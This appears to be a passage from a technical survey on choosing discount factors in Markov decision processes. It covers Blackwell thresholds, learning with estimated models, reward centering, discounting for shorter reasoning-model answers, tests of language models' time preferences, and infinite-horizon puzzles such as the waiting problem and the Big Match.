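The introduction to the paper by Allamigeon and colleagues gives the √n · log n rate without restricting it to deterministic transitions, though the theorems in the body include the restriction. The rate does not hold in general for random transitions. Boros and colleagues had already found MDPs with random transitions in 2013 whose horizon grows roughly as 2^(n/3), and the horizon of the staircase with coin flips grows as 2^(n−1).

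It also applies to their square-root bound on how many levels of Veinott's ladder are enough for Blackwell optimality. With random transitions, the general guarantee is still level n − 2.

In deterministic problems, weaker optimality criteria require a much shorter horizon. A horizon of order W · n³ is enough to guarantee an average-optimal policy, and a bias-optimal policy needs one of order W · n⁴. The table gives the values of the formulas for 21 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1.

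| Transitions | Target | 1/ρ that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Average-optimal | 6,160 |
| Deterministic | Bias-optimal | 29,260 |
| Deterministic | Blackwell-optimal | 2.8 million |
| Multiples of 1/2 | Blackwell-optimal | 3.0 trillion |

When transitions are random, a weaker optimality criterion does not shorten the horizon needed in the worst case. The two policies in the staircase example have different gains, so even average optimality requires a horizon of a million steps.

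### Computing with a discount factor near one

When the horizon is a million steps, value iteration needs about 693,000 sweeps to guarantee halving its error. A horizon of three trillion makes it impractical. Linear programming is less affected by a long horizon because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, and three trillion has only 13 digits. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to show that one can compute a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Even with their loose bound, the number of digits grows only about as the square of the number of states.

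Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a γ above the threshold can still fail if it is too near 1, because finite-precision arithmetic then captures little more than the limiting values. In the four-route example, routes C and D are both worth about 2/(1−γ), and C leads by 3(1−γ). At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸ the values are about 200 million and the lead is 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is about the smallest difference that ordinary 64-bit numbers can register at that size. If γ is any closer to 1, the computer may store the same number for both routes and return either of them. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a γ between the threshold and a practical ceiling that depends on the implementation. If the threshold lies above the ceiling, no such γ exists, and one needs exact arithmetic or a method that works through the ladder level by level.

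They also measured the trade-off with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state directly from experience. On a small navigation task whose threshold they put at about 0.83, a γ above the threshold slowed learning and one below it led to worse policies. With γ near the threshold, Q-learning learned quickly and earned close to the best average reward. But the threshold changed with the number of states and a constant in the reward function, even within one family of tasks, so a γ tuned on one task may be wrong for a similar one.

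### Learning the model from data

The bounds so far assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are known exactly. If an agent has to estimate them, the jump at ε = 0 can prevent it from finding any γ below 1 that is certain to be high enough. This happens whenever the data are consistent with both ε = 0 and small positive values of ε, however precise the estimate is.

Boone and Tuynman study this difficulty in a two-state example where the agent knows everything except a number θ, which is close to 0. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 2 per step, and staying in the second gives 2 + θ. Moving from the second state to the first gives 3, and moving from the first to the second gives 0. All rewards are noisy.

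If θ is positive, the agent should settle in the second state, and if θ is negative, in the first. If θ is exactly 0, both plans have a gain of 2, but settling in the first state is better because the agent collects 3 on the way there and 0 on the way to the second. Each value of θ has a single Blackwell-optimal policy. But an agent that solves its estimated model will keep making mistakes when θ is 0, because however much data it collects, its estimate is slightly above 0 about half the time, and it then chooses the wrong state.

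#### How HOPE handles near-ties

Boone and Tuynman's remedy is the one already mentioned, to treat near-ties as ties. Their algorithm, HOPE (Higher Order Policy iteration Epsilonized), does the following at each step t:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from all the data so far.
2. It runs policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces actions with better ones, level by level up the ladder. Actions within t^(−1/4) of the best at one level stay in contention at the next.
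3. It recommends one of the policies that remain, then takes a random action to gather more data.

The tolerance has to shrink, but more slowly than the estimation error, which falls roughly as t^(−1/2). After 10,000 steps the tolerance is 0.1 and the error is of the order of 0.01. If θ is 0, its estimate eventually stays within the tolerance, so HOPE correctly treats the gains as tied and chooses by bias. If θ is not 0, the tolerance eventually falls below it and HOPE chooses by gain. This takes about 160,000 steps for θ = 0.05 and about a trillion for θ = 0.001.

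Boone and Tuynman assume a communicating MDP so that the agent cannot get stuck among low rewards while it is still learning.

#### When the agent can stop

In the example with θ = 0, no amount of data rules out a tiny positive θ, so the agent can never be certain that the first state is the right one.

An agent can certify its answer to a given level of confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for average reward. Boone and Tuynman call any policy that satisfies them *Bellman-optimal*, meaning that no other action looks better in any state when judged by the policy's own gain and bias. At θ = 0 both plans are Bellman-optimal. Settling in the second state qualifies because, once the agent is there, moving back earns 3 but leads to a state whose value under this plan is 2 lower, for a total of 1, while staying earns 2.

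To see why uniqueness is necessary, suppose two policies are Bellman-optimal. Boone and Tuynman show that an arbitrarily small change to the MDP can make one of them the only average-optimal policy, and another such change can do this for the other. They slightly lower the reward for every action the chosen policy does not use, add a small chance of jumping between states, and adjust the rewards to compensate for the jumps. Data from the original MDP look almost the same as data from either altered version. An algorithm that stopped on the original would therefore probably stop with the same answer on both altered versions, and that answer would be wrong for at least one of them.

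Uniqueness is also sufficient, because HOPE can maintain a region around its estimated model that contains the true model with the required probability, and stop once the same policy is the unique solution throughout that region. In the bus-engine problem, for example, every other action falls short by at least 0.3 on the Bellman-optimality test, so the keep-then-replace policy is the unique solution and an agent could certify it.

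### Accepting a small loss

An agent that accepts a policy with slightly less than the best gain doesn't need the exact threshold or a way to break ties. How close to one its discount factor must be then depends on the *bias span* H, the difference in optimal bias between the best and worst starting states. For the bus engine, H is 1.

In a weakly communicating MDP, the best normalised discounted value from any state differs from the best gain by at most (1−γ)H. If we weight a policy's normalised values by how often it visits each state, they average exactly to its gain. The gain of a discount-optimal policy is therefore also within (1−γ)H of the best. To lose at most τ per step, it is enough to choose

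γ = 1 − τ/H

The payment problem shows that this bound can be exact. If the agent can later give up its improved income without paying, the MDP is communicating and H is 1 + ε. The agent refuses to pay only when 1−γ is at least ε/(1+ε), so the ε per step it loses by refusing is at most (1−γ)H, with equality at the threshold. At γ = 0.99, the agent can miss only improvements worth about 0.01 per step or less.

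#### How many samples this takes

The same idea turns a method for discounted problems into one for average reward. The agent picks γ as above, with some room for estimation error, and then learns a policy that is nearly optimal at that γ. Most of the theory assumes a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action on request. Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. The general worst-case count for discounted problems grows as the cube of 1/(1−γ). With 1−γ of order τ/H and a permitted error of order H in discounted value, it comes to

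S · A · H/τ³

apart from constants and logarithms. Halving the permitted loss takes eight times as many samples.

Zurek and Chen (2023) showed in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* that the cube overestimates the number of samples needed here. In the worst discounted problems, values differ between states by as much as 1/(1−γ), so a small error in a transition probability has a large effect. When the bias span is H and γ is at least 1 − 1/H, the values differ much less, and one factor of 1/(1−γ) becomes H. The number of samples needed falls to S · A · H/τ², so halving the loss takes only four times as many.

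In MDPs that are not weakly communicating, such as the staircase, H alone does not determine how many samples are needed. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, add a second quantity, B, for the time the process can spend in states it eventually leaves for good. The sample count becomes S · A · (B + H)/τ², and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. On the 21-state staircase, an agent that keeps trying takes about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the top, so B is at least that large.

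The current result for weakly communicating MDPs, which Zurek and Chen published in November 2026, removes the remaining logarithms of 1/τ. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, solving the estimated MDP with a suitably tuned discount factor takes a number of samples proportional to

S · A · H · log(SA/δ)/τ²

A matching lower bound holds for methods that fix in advance how often to sample each action, so for these methods only the constant can still be improved.

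They also show that the estimated MDP can be solved directly for average reward, without discounting. This takes S · A · D · log(SA/δ)/τ² samples in a communicating MDP with diameter D. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bias span is never larger than the diameter and can be far smaller. For example, a room that takes a thousand steps to reach and one step to leave makes the diameter at least 1,000 but may hardly affect the span. Discounting has the better guarantee in such cases. However, the direct method can be run without knowing D, whereas setting γ to 1 − τ/H requires knowing H.

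If the model of the environment is wrong, H may be wrong too. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the discounted approach to robust MDPs. It defines a separate bias span for the worst case and proves that this span and the ordinary one can vary independently. A discount factor that suits the estimated model may therefore be too low for the robust problem.

#### Raising the discount factor during learning

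An agent that does not know H can start with a low γ and raise it as it learns. Jin, Blanchet and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Q-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a version of Q-learning that samples every action in every state once per round. To estimate the best average reward, they set the discount factor in round t to

γₜ = 1 − t^(−1/5)

and reduce the learning rate on a matching schedule. The algorithm needs no information about the MDP in advance, and a user can stop it at any time.

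The guarantees are much weaker than those for a well-chosen fixed γ. They depend on the mixing time, the number of steps any policy needs before its starting state hardly matters. The number of samples grows as the fifth power of the ratio of mixing time to permitted error. Finding a good policy uses a different schedule and raises the exponent to eight, so halving the permitted loss takes 256 times as many samples. Jin and colleagues see "tremendous room for improvement". So many samples are needed partly because the schedule raises γ slowly, reaching 0.9 after 100,000 rounds and 0.99 only after ten billion.

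## Discount factors near one in trained systems

People who train AI systems rarely know the Blackwell threshold of a task, so they choose γ by experiment. In tasks that end, γ = 1 gives a workable objective, and a slightly lower γ favours finishing sooner. In tasks that never end, a γ near 1 substitutes for average reward, but many learning algorithms perform badly when γ is that high.

### Shorter answers from reasoning models

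Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as one step, and the state is the text so far. Answers have a maximum length, so the total reward is finite without discounting. At γ = 1, a policy's value is its probability of answering correctly, and a correct answer of 2,000 tokens counts as much as one of 200.

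With γ below 1, the value becomes the success probability multiplied by γ^length. Suppose a model can adopt one of three policies, each with answers of a fixed length:

| Policy | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9998 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, 1,000 steps | 0.331 | 0.737 | 0.814 | 0.9 |
| 90% correct, 600 steps | 0.494 | 0.798 | 0.848 | 0.9 |
| 80% correct, 200 steps | 0.655 | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.8 |

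The 1,000-step policy beats the 200-step policy only when γ^800 exceeds 8/9, which requires γ above about 0.99985. The 600-step policy is as accurate as the 1,000-step policy but shorter, so it beats the 1,000-step policy at every γ below 1 and ties with it at γ = 1. The 600-step policy beats the 200-step policy when γ is above about 0.9997, which is the Blackwell threshold for this choice.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this pattern is general. If p is a policy's success probability and L the mean length of its successful answers, then

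value = p · [1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)] + a remainder of order (1−γ)²

As γ approaches 1, policies are ranked first by accuracy, and by length only when they are equally accurate. In Veinott's ladder, every policy here has a gain of 0, accuracy is the bias (n = 0), and length first matters at n = 1. This ranking also holds when the agent is limited to a restricted set of policies, as a neural network is.

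Every Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest successful answers on average. The paper's appendix also includes the converse as a corollary, but it is not true in general. For example, a policy that takes 200 steps on half the questions and 1,000 on the other half has the same mean length as one that always takes 600, but a higher discounted value at every γ below 1.

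#### Training with the discount

Ayoub and colleagues trained four openly available models with and without a discount. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Three details of the method kept the discount from doing damage:

- They discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent, because the models sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.
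- They penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. Without this penalty, a model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.
- Where it mattered, they adjusted the number of sampled answers so that the discounted and undiscounted runs trained on similar amounts of text.

The two smaller models were trained and tested on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The two larger models were trained on a separate mathematics dataset and evaluated on four other tests.

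| Model | Test | Accuracy %, γ = 1 | Accuracy %, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
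| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.2 percentage points.

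The theorem does not predict the gains in accuracy. If the undiscounted run had found the most accurate policy, no discounted run could have beaten it on the same questions. Some of the gains may be noise, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and Phi-4's improvement there is equivalent to fewer than two. Training at γ = 1 may also not have reached the best policy. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning may also generalise better to new problems, but leave this for future work.

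The theory also does not supply a value for γ. Ayoub and colleagues derive a bound on the threshold, but it depends on the astronomically large number of possible texts. They instead lowered γ until training accuracy began to drop, then reported the setting with the shortest answers whose training accuracy still matched that of the undiscounted run. The match is therefore partly a result of selection, and the test scores are better evidence. With a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors kept shortening the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as the 200-step policy in the example does.

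### How γ drops out in tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as controlling a data centre, never end. Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that discounting cannot define the objective in such tasks when the agent is too small to represent every policy. If an agent can store a separate action for each state, some policy is best from every state. A neural network can represent only some policies, and typically each of them is better than another from some states and worse from others, so choosing between them requires a single score for each policy. One natural score is the average of the policy's discounted values, weighted by how often the policy visits each state.

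Suppose the agent starts in a state drawn at random with those weights. Its next state then has the same distribution, and so does every later one, so the expected reward at each step is the gain g. The policy's score is

g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy. The ranking therefore depends only on the gain, whatever the value of γ.

An algorithm that maximises discounted value from the current state can still miss the highest gain, as in the bus-engine problem at γ = 0.5:

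| Policy | Value, low mileage | Value, high mileage | Average over visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace when worn | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Never replace | 1.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Never replacing the engine has the higher value from both states but the lower average, because the engine ends up permanently worn. Q-learning would learn never to replace it.

One could instead score each policy by its discounted value from the agent's starting state. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of the agent's life, and that the agent may never return to that state. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objection. The objection is good if the discount is artificial, but a firm that faces a real interest rate does care most about the rewards that follow from its current state, so the value from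 the starting state is the right score for the firm.

Raising γ above the Blackwell threshold would solve the problem in principle. But the designer does not know the threshold, and Naik and colleagues point out that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

### Reward centering

The instability comes largely from the g/(1−γ) term in a policy's value, which is the same for every state and grows without limit as γ approaches one. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which moving from A to B earns 3 and the other two moves earn nothing, so the gain g is 1. At γ = 0.8 the states are worth 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent chooses actions using the differences between state values, and at γ = 0.99 a 1 per cent error in one estimate is about as large as the difference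 between C and either of the other states.

Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward before the agent learns from it, which removes the g/(1−γ) term from the values. In the loop, the centred values at γ = 0.99 are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, close to the biases of 1, −1 and 0. At γ = 1 the centred values equal the biases, and the method becomes a form of average-reward learning.

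The simpler of two ways for the agent to estimate the average reward is to keep a running average of past rewards. This estimate can be wrong when the agent learns about one policy while following another, for example while exploring. In a seven-state test, the policy under study had an average reward of 0.25, but the agent's behaviour earned more, so the running average rose to about 0.5. An error of k in the estimate shifts every value by k/(1−γ), so the error of about 0.25 in this test shifts every value by about 25 at γ = 0.99.

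The second way, value-based centering, uses the prediction error from which the agent already learns:

δ = reward − estimated average + γ × (value estimate for the next state) − (value estimate for the current state)

The agent moves both its value estimate and its estimate of the average reward by a fraction of δ.

Naik and colleagues tested value-based centering with Q-learning on a queueing task, in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on how many servers are free. They recorded the typical size of the values it learned:

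| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

Given the first two rows, uncentred values should be about 2,700 at γ = 0.999. The learned values reached only about half that, which suggests they were still climbing when training stopped. Performance got worse at high discount factors without centring, but kept improving all the way to γ = 1 with it. Results were broadly similar on three other tasks (pushing a puck, balancing a pendulum and catching falling fruit).

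Centering suits only tasks that never end. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. After centering, every reward is 0, so the agent no longer gains by reaching the goal sooner. For a reasoning model, subtracting a positive constant from the reward at every token would penalize longer outputs.

#### Larger tests

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested centering on 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. Without centering, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the average reward in 53 of 60 combinations of robot task and algorithm, though some of the drops were not statistically significant. On a humanoid robot that the simulator reset after falls, the four algorithms lost between 42 and 75 per cent of their advantage over random behaviour. A higher γ brings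 the objective closer to average reward, so the losses most likely come from the learning process rather than the objective. But on a simulated swimmer, two of the four algorithms increased their advantage about eightfold at the higher γ.

Centering improved the algorithms or left them about as good as before. Their average improvements on the robot tasks ranged from 9 to 158 per cent. The highest figure is misleading because the algorithm that achieved it, soft actor-critic, improved by 2,273 per cent on the swimmer and by about 7 per cent on average on the other 14 tasks. In the smaller experiments of 2024, centering had removed the harm from a high γ. Here it greatly reduced the harm but did not remove it, and Wan and colleagues conclude that γ may still need tuning.

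Value-based centering can itself cause problems in deep networks. Rojas and Lee (2026) offer an explanation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*. In a lookup table, an update changes the value estimate by exactly the step size times δ. In a network, one update changes many estimates, and the actual change can be quite different from that amount. The proof that the average-reward estimate converges relies on the actual change, but the usual code uses δ. The discrepancy can build up in the average-reward estimate, which feeds back into δ.

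Rojas and Lee propose updating the average-reward estimate from the actual change in the network's predictions. In an average-reward version of Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout, the usual update could make this estimate diverge, and the new update reduced the instability. With reward centering on Pong, both updates were stable, but the agent scored higher with the new one.

Other researchers have used centering in practice. *ReBound* (2026) applies it to fast driving, where the agent keeps learning through collisions and recoveries instead of treating each crash as the end of an episode. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the plain running average to train robots without timed restarts.

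### When a lower discount factor gives a better policy

An agent with little data may earn more in the long run by planning with a lower γ. If it knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities, errors in those estimates cannot affect its choice at γ = 0, because it picks the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, its choice depends more on the estimates, and a larger number of policies could come out as optimal, including some that only fit the noise in the data.

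Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed this form of overfitting in 2015. *POMRL* (2022) describes their measure, planning loss, as the value an agent loses by planning with a lower γ in an estimated model, judged in the true environment at the original γ. Their upper bound on this loss combines an error from neglecting distant rewards, which shrinks as γ rises, with an estimation error that grows with γ and vanishes with unlimited data. The best γ for planning is therefore an intermediate value that rises as the agent collects more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) revisits this result on small random MDPs, using 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps.

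*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that lowering γ has the same effect on an agent's choices as adding to its model a probability ε that the next state will be uniformly random, whatever the agent does. The random jump has the same expected value after every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The rest of the future is weighted by γ(1−ε). An agent that lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore makes the same choices as one that keeps γ at 0.99 but assumes that one step in eleven leads to a random state.

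Later work finds similar effects in other settings. According to *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a lower γ performs about as well as a standard penalty on large parameters when the agent stores its values in a table, but the two methods can differ when the agent uses function approximation. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the same trade-off for an agent that must infer rewards from a few expert demonstrations. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that cannot observe the full state, and compares short-horizon policies with the policy optimal at the Blackwell threshold.

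These results do not support impatience as a goal, because the agent plans with a lower γ but is still evaluated with the original, higher one. A low γ is also a poor safeguard when the reward is far away, as on the coin-flip staircase.

Scarce data and the g/(1−γ) term are separate reasons for choosing a lower γ, and centering addresses only the g/(1−γ) term. Wan and colleagues trained simulated robots for a million steps with centering and in many cases still got worse results at high discount factors. The experiments do not establish how much of this was due to overfitting.

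### How patient are trained language models?

The γ used to train a language model does not measure how patient the finished model is. In the reasoning experiments, the discount applies to tokens. At γ = 0.9998, a correct answer earns 11 per cent less after 600 tokens of reasoning than after none. This is little evidence of how the model would choose between $1,000 today and $2,000 next year, since it can state either choice in the same number of tokens. Researchers measure patience over calendar time by giving finished models such choices.

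*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the future sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 today, and they drew a discount curve from these sums. The curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o was close to hyperbolic, with a reward n months away having weight 1/(1 + kn) for some constant k. Exponential discounting, with a single γ per month, fitted poorly. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size.

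No single γ describes a hyperbolic discounter. If k is 0.1, the first month of delay lowers a reward's weight by 9 per cent, but going from 60 months to 61 lowers it by only 1.4 per cent. The weights also add up to infinity, so hyperbolic discounting cannot keep the total reward of a never-ending task finite, as Naik and colleagues noted in 2019.

Mazeika and colleagues infer from the shape of the curves that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The shape alone does not establish this, because the weight also depends on k. With k = 0.1, a reward five years away keeps 14 per cent of its weight, compared with 55 per cent under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99 per month. The main analysis also left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

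Models' choices between sooner and later rewards may often be inconsistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Most of the models, including several trained to reason, did not show the expected pattern of choosing the later sum more often as the premium for waiting rose and less often as the delay grew. To account for such inconsistency, *EconEvals* (2025) reports a reliability score alongside the yearly interest rate that best fits each model's choices. It also tests whether models can do the calculation by telling them to apply a stated interest rate.

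Even a consistent curve may not describe the model's own preferences. In *EconEvals*, the model chooses on behalf of a user, so its answer may reflect what it expects the user to want. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that preferred a smaller sum sooner to 20 cents in four weeks explained that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but imitation of human choices would also explain a hyperbolic curve, since people tend to discount hyperbolically. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses similar forced choices to study the internal activity behind a model's answer, which could provide evidence independent of the model's explanation.

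One could test whether the training discount affects this kind of patience by training copies of the same model at several values of γ and offering each copy the same choices about money. Ayoub and colleagues trained models at different discount factors but measured only accuracy and length. Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences, but in models that others had already trained.

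## Two problems in which the limiting policy fails

In a finite MDP, one policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, so the limit of the optimal policies is also good. With infinitely many states, or with an opponent, the optimal policy can keep changing as γ approaches 1. The optimal policies may then approach a policy that earns no reward, even though the best attainable value stays high.

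### Waiting for a better reward

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can stop once, at a step of its choice. Stopping at step k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k, and every other step gives 0. The reward for stopping is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10, and rises towards 1. An agent that never stops gets 0.

If a reward at step k has weight γᵏ, stopping then is worth γᵏ(k − 1)/k. Waiting one more step is better when

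γ · k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k

which simplifies to k < 1/√(1−γ). The agent should therefore stop at the first step that is at least 1/√(1−γ). If 1/√(1−γ) is a whole number, the step after it is equally good.

| γ | Best step | Value of the best step | Value of stopping at step 100 | Value of never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.814 | 0.362 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0 |
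| 0.999999 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0 |
| limit | none | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

The best attainable value tends to 1 as γ approaches 1. But at any given step k, every agent with γ above 1 − 1/k² waits, so the limiting policy waits at every step and earns 0. The gap between the limit of the optimal values and the value of the limiting policy is therefore 1, the largest possible.

Hutter's own calculation uses a lifetime of m steps without discounting. The best plan is to stop at the last step, so in the limit as m grows, the agent never stops ("immortal agents are lazy"). Hutter adds that the limiting policy for γ → 1 can also perform very badly.

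No policy is Blackwell-optimal in this problem, because stopping at step k is worse than stopping at step k + 1 once γ exceeds 1 − 1/k². Blackwell's proof for finite MDPs relies on a last discount factor beyond which no two policies switch order. Here any two stopping times switch order at most once, but neighbouring ones switch at 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, 24/25 and so on, so there is no last switch before 1.

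Veinott's ladder does not pick out an optimal stopping time either. Every stopping time k has a gain of 0 and a bias of (k − 1)/k, so none has the highest bias. The difficulty remains if the agent receives (k − 1)/k at every step from k onwards instead of only once. The normalised values are then those in the table, and no stopping time has the highest gain.

### What restores an optimal policy

The reward depends on how long the agent has waited, so each step needs its own state. If the reward stops growing at step 1,000, the problem has finitely many states, and stopping at step 1,000 is optimal for every γ from about 0.999999 up to 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy exists for any such cap, but the Blackwell threshold approaches 1 as the cap rises.

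One can also keep the infinitely many states but limit how much the distant future matters. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) does this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over a weighted mixture of all computable environments. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility for each complete history of actions and observations. They give the waiting problem without discounting as their example of a utility function with no optimal policy.

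An optimal policy does exist if the utility function is continuous. Continuity at an endless history means that, as n grows, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories sharing its first n steps both approach the utility of that history.

If the agent waits forever, the history has utility 0. Without discounting, a history that begins with n waits can still have utility arbitrarily close to 1, however large n is, so the utility function is not continuous. With γ below 1, a history that begins with n waits has utility less than γⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

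To see why continuity is enough, take a series of policies whose values approach the best attainable value. Because the agent has only finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, some of these policies must agree with one another for longer and longer initial stretches, and these approach a limiting policy. By continuity, the value of the limiting policy is the limit of their values, so it is optimal. In the waiting problem, the plans to stop at steps 1, 2, 3, … approach the policy of never stopping, but their values tend to 1 and its value is 0.

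Continuity of the utility function is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. If stopping gave a reward of 1 at every step, the undiscounted utility function would still be discontinuous, but stopping immediately would be optimal. Discounting makes the utility function continuous for every γ below 1.

### Settling for nearly optimal, or binding oneself

The waiting problem also appears in philosophy. In 1983 John Pollock asked when an immortal owner should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves for ever (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Waiting another day is always better than opening the bottle now, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

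One response is to accept a nearly optimal plan. In the table, stopping at step 100 is worth 0.99 in the limit, and stopping later gives a value even closer to 1. For any permitted loss, however small, a single stopping time keeps within that loss for every γ close enough to 1. But someone still has to choose the permitted loss, and that choice is about as arbitrary as choosing γ.

The agent also has to keep to its plan. At step 100, waiting one more step still raises the payment by 1/10,100, so an agent that reconsiders without discounting has a reason to wait again. Hutter gives the example of an agent that always plans two steps ahead. At every step its best plan is to wait now and stop at the next step, so it never stops. An agent with a fixed γ below 1 avoids this problem because its best stopping time stays the same as time passes.

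*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses several puzzles in which infinitely many sensible choices together lead to disaster. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She wants as many as possible, but will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any particular piece is better than leaving it, whatever she does about the others, because one piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. But if she reasons this way about every piece, she takes them all and is expelled.

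Their defence of standard decision theory depends on whether Eve can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she may decide to take a million pieces and stop. They argue that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and concludes that we should reject it.

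Binding prevents the disaster whether or not the principle is right, but it does not produce an optimal plan, because a plan to take a million and one pieces would be even better.

### The Big Match

An opponent can make the limiting policy fail even with only three states. A stochastic game is like an MDP with more than one player, whose actions together determine the rewards and the next state. Gillette introduced a two-player stochastic game called the Big Match in 1957. In *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman present it as a variant of an ancient game in which one player guesses whether the other is hiding an odd or even number of pebbles.

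At each step the player chooses to continue or to commit, and the opponent simultaneously guesses which. The player earns 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. Committing is irreversible, and the reward from that step repeats forever.

| | Opponent guesses "commit" | Opponent guesses "continue" |
|---|---|---|
| Player commits | 0 for ever | 1 for ever |
| Player continues | 1 now, and the game goes on | 0 now, and the game goes on |

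The opponent can hold the player to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin for each guess. To find out what the player can secure at a given γ, let v be the normalised value of the game and p the probability of committing at each step. The player's expected value is

- p + (1 − p)γv if the opponent guesses "continue"
- (1 − p)(1 − γ + γv) if the opponent guesses "commit"

The player should choose p so that the two are equal, because the opponent will pick whichever guess gives the player less. The terms containing v cancel, leaving p = (1 − p)(1 − γ), or

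p = (1−γ)/(2−γ)

Setting v equal to either expression then gives v = 1/2 at every γ. The optimal probability of committing is 1/11 at γ = 0.9, 1/101 at 0.99 and 1/1,001 at 0.999.

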